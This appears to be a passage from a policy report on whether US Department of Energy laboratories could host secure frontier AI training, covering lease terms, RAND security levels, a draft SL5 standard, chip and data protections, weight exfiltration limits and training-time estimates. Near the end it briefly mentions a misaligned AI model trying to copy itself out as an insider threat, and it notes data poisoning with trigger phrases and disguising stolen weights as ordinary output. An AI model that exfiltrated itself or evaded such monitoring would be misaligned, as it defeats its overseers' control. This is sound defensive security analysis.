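DOE's review of foreign influence over the developer and other project participants is the nearest thing to counterintelligence. It could reveal a hidden foreign investor but would be much less likely to find an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service. DOE may share its findings with other federal agencies, but the solicitation doesn't require it to warn the tenant.

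DOE's standard offer is land only, and the tenant has to find the electricity. When DOE describes the advantages of being near a laboratory, it mentions research partnerships, new computing hardware and skilled workers. In the Oak Ridge solicitation, DOE asked developers of the 95-acre tract to explain how the laboratory's proximity could help innovation, but not how it could help protect the data center.

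A tenant may be able to buy some protection separately. The Oak Ridge lease excludes government services "unless as otherwise negotiated", and DOE has historically encouraged companies that lease land at Idaho to sign service contracts with the laboratory contractor. Such a contract might cover guards or emergency services. However, there seems to be no public price list or sign that a developer has asked for counterintelligence support. The tenant could also have computing to offer in exchange, since McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that applicants at Idaho could discuss providing computing resources.

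A lease has one clear advantage over a user agreement for a developer worried about the government seeing what is on its computers. The Oak Ridge lease requirements let officials enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, but, unlike NERSC's user agreement, they do not give officials the right to inspect the computers' contents.

### Leases that are not public

These answers come from solicitations, and a signed lease could be stricter or more generous. DOE doesn't appear to have published a lease for Portsmouth or Paducah, and OpenAI's agreement with SB Energy isn't public. It's therefore unknown whether OpenAI has asked for armed guards, vetted construction workers or a separate network for training, or who would pay for them. OpenAI has promised an annual report on its commitments in Ohio, on subjects including local hiring, water, energy and community investment.

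The leases could offer a way to better protect model weights. DOE controls land that developers want, and it was still negotiating leases in the summer of 2026. It could revive the conditions from Biden's order by writing them into each lease, without waiting for Congress to regulate AI companies.

The drawback of attaching expensive security conditions to a lease is that a developer could avoid them by building on private land. SB Energy's permit applications show that this land might be just across the road. Any terms that DOE attached to the federal part of the Portsmouth campus wouldn't automatically apply to the 1,000 private acres, even if OpenAI used both parts to train the same model. Conditions would work better if DOE offered something that a private landowner can't, such as guards, cleared staff or warnings about foreign spies, none of which the standard lease includes.

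NNSA still has to complete its security evaluations at Savannah River, but they may be meant to protect the nuclear site from the data center. The Oak Ridge solicitation similarly bans any structure or activity that would harm the security of DOE's site, which matters when a project brings thousands of construction workers close to nuclear material. An evaluation of that kind could approve a data center that poses no danger to the nuclear site but is poorly defended against a foreign intelligence service.

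## What training a frontier model inside a secure laboratory would require

DOE's standard lease provides land and leaves the tenant to defend its own data center. Some researchers want the government to help build sites that could protect a frontier model from the most capable foreign intelligence services. Only a few of their proposals name the national laboratories, and none of those explains in detail how a company would train a model there.

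### RAND's five security levels

Many of the proposals use a scale that RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, developed for protecting model weights. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is a set of protections that should stop attackers of a given strength. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Time for a developer to reach it |
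|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | – |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | – |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 2–3 years |
| SL5 | The same hackers on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | At least 5 years, with government help |

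The times in the last column are estimates from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring the company business.

DOE doesn't rate its laboratories on this scale. The open computing centers, with their "moderate" federal protections, are almost certainly well below SL5. The classified machines have much of what SL5 calls for, such as isolated networks and cleared staff, but they weren't built to train a commercial model. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility anywhere can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a capable state that has made stealing it a priority.

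### Who wants the government to host AI

Gekker and colleagues come closest to proposing that companies train at the laboratories. They call DOE and its laboratories "natural starting points" for giving private developers secure computing, because DOE already protects nuclear materials and secrets. They think the department's existing infrastructure and security practices could be scaled up for frontier AI. But they don't choose a laboratory or say who would own the computers.

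Nevo's plan is more definite, but the laboratories serve mainly as a model for how to run the sites. The government would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether it could convert an existing site. The defense or energy department would then build small pilot sites for inference, which could also house a model found to be dangerous after it was trained. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and run them through partnerships similar to the contracts for DOE's laboratories.

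The best-known bill on the subject, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* of 2024, was about the government's own models. It would have given DOE $2.4 billion a year for five years and created at least eight AI centers at the laboratories. DOE would have built computers and trained large models for science, energy and national security, with companies as partners. The bill's definition of frontier AI included any model with more than a trillion weights. A later Senate text from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski dropped the guaranteed $30 million a year for each center. Neither version would have given a company a place to train its own flagship model. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

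Congress funded a small part of the idea later that year. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave DOE $150 million to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models". That is about 6% of what the 2024 bill would have provided in one year.

Other proposals call for government help with security but leave the location open. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, considers how the government could set up and protect a national project to build extremely capable AI. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* recommends a federal security partnership and faster permits for private data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, and expects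 that, at the highest security levels, developers will need advice from intelligence agencies.

Under a narrower Pentagon plan, AI companies would train special versions of their models on secret military data in classified environments, according to Developments Today's *A Classified Training Environment for AI Models*, which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The government would be the customer, as it is on Venado.

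Some proposals would instead have government laboratories assess AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that DOE's laboratories help decide how hazardous a model is and what protection it needs. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department to measure and evaluate AI.

Smaller developers could benefit most from sharing a secure site, but they get little attention. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that very strict security rules could shut small firms out of the market. A shared site might prevent that, but only if the government reserved space there for companies that couldn't outbid OpenAI or Google.

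### Chips, code and data on the way in

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of a site secure enough for training. It is a first draft from a nonprofit task force, with contributions from security staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The whole site would be on a network with no outside connection. Smaller "Weight Enclaves" within that network would be the only places where computers could read the model's weights.

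Before accepting a shipment of AI chips, the developer would test a sample and inspect it for counterfeits and tampering. The draft also requires chips that encrypt the data passing between them and can block access from the rest of the computer, so that a hacker who controlled the main processor still couldn't read the weights. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. For example, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Years before buying the chips, developers would need to persuade chipmakers to add the missing features.

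The laboratories could help with that, because they have long worked with chipmakers on new designs. NNSA says its work with Nvidia produced faster processors with more memory bandwidth, but doesn't mention protection against theft. The way laboratories install machines is less suitable. El Capitan spent months on an open network, and a developer worried about tampering would want stricter supervision than it had then, starting the day the chips arrived.

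The training data would be easy to carry in. At about four bytes per token, the 20 trillion tokens for the hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier would take up 80 terabytes and fit on a few drives. Making sure the text was safe would be much harder. An adversary could publish web pages designed to make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, an attack called data poisoning. Under the draft, outside data would wait in a separate staging area while software checked it and people reviewed whatever the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks can't reliably stop a sophisticated adversary.

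The laboratories' experience with weapons simulations is of limited use for training a frontier model, because those simulations don't learn from millions of web pages written by strangers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), a draft from the government's standards institute, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers. It finds that the part of the system that connects users and outside networks handles far more work in an AI data center. The storage in an AI data center also regularly takes in outside data and may share models with other organizations.

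### People and daily changes

Only US citizens can get a clearance, which would affect a large share of AI researchers. MacroPolo, a US research group, estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but many of a developer's best engineers could still be unable to work at a classified site.

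The operator of a secure but unclassified site could set its own rules for vetting staff. The SL5 draft replaces government clearances with five levels of private vetting, and a private scheme wouldn't have to exclude every foreign citizen. But a company can't investigate people as thoroughly as the government can. Thiergart and colleagues say developers may still need government involvement to vet people well enough, whether through classified contracts or a new law.

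Under the draft's rules, researchers who don't handle weights would work on the broader isolated network, which could extend to offices in places such as San Francisco. But every terminal on that network would be inside a protected area, and only people with the highest level of vetting could enter such an area without an escort. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Under these rules, a researcher who only wanted to test a new idea on a small model would need either the same vetting as someone in charge of the weights or a constant escort.

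During a training run, engineers adjust the code when hundreds of chips fail or the model's error suddenly rises, which may happen in the middle of the night. Before a change could run inside a Weight Enclave, they would have to test it elsewhere and get it cryptographically signed. If each of 100,000 chips cost $3 an hour, waiting a day for approval would cost $7.2 million.

A developer could test changes on a smaller cluster that held no valuable weights, much as Livermore reproduces El Capitan's faults on Tuolumne, and send only the finished code to the enclave. These tests would miss the faults that appear only at full scale.

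### Getting the weights out

A classified network is designed to keep information in, but a commercial developer earns most of its money by putting copies of its model in data centers around the world. To take the weights out, even a developer that had used only public data would have to prove that no other data had got into them, because reviewers can't check weights for secrets by reading them.

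The SL5 draft avoids this problem because the site would not be classified. The developer's own security chief would approve the facility, and the developer could release its weights, on encrypted drives, if two authorized people consented. Avoiding the problem is a good reason not to train commercial models on a machine like El Capitan, even if it had room for them.

The developer could instead keep the weights inside and send out only the model's answers, but then it would have to limit how fast data could leave. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that physically caps the outgoing flow, so that a thief who got past every other defense would still need too long to copy the weights. They note that this works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs.

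Some rough numbers show how badly the cap would suit a commercial service. To make a two-terabyte file take a year to leak, the cap would have to be about 63 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, that is enough to send about 320 people 50 tokens a second each. A service answering a million people at once at the same speed would need 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate the weights could leave in under three hours. (The thief would still have to disguise them as ordinary answers, which monitoring might detect.)

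RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says the government could build SL5 sites for inference now, using proven technology such as data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. But the sites would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people would be allowed inside, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

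Copies in ordinary data centers need a different kind of protection, such as confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. Irregular, which published a paper on the method with Anthropic, notes that RAND strongly recommends it for models that need SL4 or SL5. Confidential computing could protect the copies anywhere, but today's chips have the gaps described above.

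Secure training is still useful if the developer delays releasing the model or never releases it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They expect such a company to get more value from using the model internally than from selling access to it, so the weights could stay in the enclave for a long time. For an ordinary commercial model, the secure site would protect the weights only during the months before release.

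Like the model's weights, "algorithmic insights" such as a new training method are worth stealing. RAND has developed a separate set of security levels for these insights and identified 44 ways to steal them. A cap on outgoing data would do almost nothing to stop an engineer from memorizing an insight and taking it elsewhere.

### How long a laboratory machine would take

The SL5 draft requires each Weight Enclave to fit in a single facility, and enclaves at different sites can't have a direct network connection. A developer would therefore need one site big enough for the whole run, unless it found a way to train by moving drives between sites. The length of a training run is:

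days = C / (N × p × u × 86,400)

C is the number of operations training needs, N is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak operations per second, and u is the fraction of that peak the software achieves. A day has 86,400 seconds.

El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD processors. Each can do about 9.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common choice for AI training. The value of u is less certain. Commercial developers report about 40% on clusters built for AI. A team led by the University of Maryland reported about 22% in 2024 when it used a little under half of Frontier for training, so 20% is a reasonable guess for all of El Capitan.

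AI companies rarely publish C. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. On El Capitan at 20%, a run of that size would take:

5 × 10²⁶ / (44,500 × 9.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2 × 86,400) ≈ 663 days

Epoch AI also found that the computation used to train frontier models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. If that growth continued, a frontier training run in late 2026 would need about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, though this extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

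| Site | Fraction of peak | Hypothetical trillion-weight model | Grok 4 | Extrapolated run in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 20% | 159 days | 663 days | 14.5 years |
| El Capitan | 40% | 80 days | 332 days | 7.3 years |
| Solstice (planned) | 40% | 15 days | 64 days | 1.4 years |
| Gigawatt campus | 40% | 4 days | 16 days | 129 days |

The last two rows assume 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Solstice and 400,000 at the campus, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve all the times, but failures and restarts would lengthen them.

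El Capitan could therefore train a model that was at the frontier a few years ago, but training a current one would take too long to be useful. A gigawatt campus, with about 34 times the power, could train a current frontier model in about four months.

In October 2025 DOE announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build Solstice at Argonne, along with a smaller machine called Equinox, which would have 10,000 Blackwell chips. If Solstice is built as announced, it will be the first laboratory machine large enough for a run like Grok 4's. It would still need more than a year to complete a run of the size extrapolated for late 2026. At the campus's ratio of chips to power, it would draw about 250 megawatts, more than six times what Aurora uses.

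Argonne's Solstice is the laboratory machine that best fits the size of frontier training, but Argonne's supercomputers are for open science. The usual user agreements would give a developer protection meant mainly to keep out competitors, which is probably the wrong kind of security for frontier training.

### AI models the laboratories have trained

Laboratory scientists have already tested the training of very large models on their own machines. In 2023 an Oak Ridge team measured how fast Frontier could train a trillion-parameter model, without training it to completion. The team used about 3,000 of Frontier's processors and reached 32% of their peak speed. The Maryland team reached a lower percentage on many more processors, which suggests how much efficiency a run can lose as it grows. Argonne's AuroraGPT project, which aims to build large models for science, began with a model of only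 7 billion parameters.

The three weapons laboratories have also trained a model together, in a project that Sandia led. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) describes the method, called federated learning. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data. The software then exchanges the updated weights, averages them into a single model and sends it back for the next round. The data never leaves the laboratory that owns it, which matters because some of it is hard to share even among the three.

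This is an achievement in secure training, but it protects the data by moving the weights between laboratories, and an AI developer cares more about protecting the weights than the data. Each copy of the hypothetical trillion-weight model sent between laboratories would be two terabytes, and under the SL5 draft the developer would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

The laboratories also want secure training capacity for themselves. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing at an NNSA program, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need an "enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain" models on classified data. A company that wanted to use the same computers would have to compete with their owners for computing time.

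### What hosting would offer, and what it would cost

Hosting makes most sense if companies won't pay for enough security themselves. A developer suffers only part of the harm from an attack. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model and saves it for a war. The flaw wouldn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer would have little financial reason to look for it. IFP (2025) adds that a company could fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. If the government paid for part of a shared site, no company would have to bear the cost alone.

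The government also has security resources that no company has, including armed guards with legal powers, investigators who can examine a person's finances and foreign contacts in depth, and counterintelligence officers who may already know which employees a foreign service is trying to recruit. Gekker and colleagues argue that SL5 is impossible without this kind of help. At a shared site, several developers could use the same guards, shielded buildings and vetting staff, under contracts that might last more than 20 years.

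Developers could get much of that help while staying in their own data centers, however. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving them more access to the government's vetting programs and to its teams that test defenses by trying to break in. They expect voluntary cooperation to improve security only in some areas, and think mandatory standards would achieve the most at the highest cost to industry. Under either approach, the case for hosting depends on protections tied to a place, such as guards, shielded buildings and isolated networks.

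A shared site would also be a more attractive target than a single developer's site, because it would hold several developers' weights, methods and data. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says sites that train frontier models already have an "unprecedented concentration of value", because they keep all three in one place. Supporters could reply that it is easier to guard one site very well than five sites adequately, but that is persuasive only if each developer's systems are separate, so that a thief who got into one couldn't reach the others.

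The most immediate problem is delay. If Gekker and colleagues are right that SL5 takes at least five years, a project that began when they published their estimate in July 2026 would finish in 2031 at the earliest. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but that is a goal rather than a forecast. Both groups recommend starting early on the slowest parts, which would help with the models of the 2030s but not with a model being trained now.

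Funding could be as serious a constraint as time. Brookfield's Paducah project is priced at more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts. At that rate, Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars would buy a gigawatt or less, before the extra cost of SL5. The developers could supply the chips, as they do in the leased campuses, and the government could pay only for the added security. This would make the plan affordable, but the site would be more like a leased campus with extra security than a national laboratory.

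Developers might also worry about giving the government more power over them. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the United States will extend its control over AI companies one policy at a time, and take them over completely only as a last resort. A government that owned the building could read a company's files or shut down its training far more easily than it can now. A contract could forbid the government from inspecting what is on the computers, and DOE's lease terms at Oak Ridge already give it no right to do so. But the government would still control access to the site and could refuse to renew the contract, so a developer would probably want to keep enough computing elsewhere to be able to leave.

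Staff losses are harder to prevent by contract. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and make an employer less attractive to talented people. The usual answer is that few employees need access to the weights, so the strictest rules can apply to a small group. The SL5 draft doesn't yet achieve this, since almost everyone on the isolated network would need top-level vetting or an escort. AI systems may eventually do enough of the research that the site needs far fewer staff. But a smaller staff wouldn't remove the threat from AI insiders. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, and their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

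A laboratory site carries a risk of escalation that a private campus doesn't. In the CSIS analysis, Jacob Wentz warns that hackers looking for commercial AI secrets near a weapons laboratory might also find information related to nuclear weapons. The government could mistake their attack for one on the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully. Wentz thinks the same risk might deter some attackers. Keeping AI training on separate networks, or at a site with no nuclear work, would reduce the chance of a mistake, but a site far from the weapons laboratories couldn't easily use their guards and counterintelligence staff.
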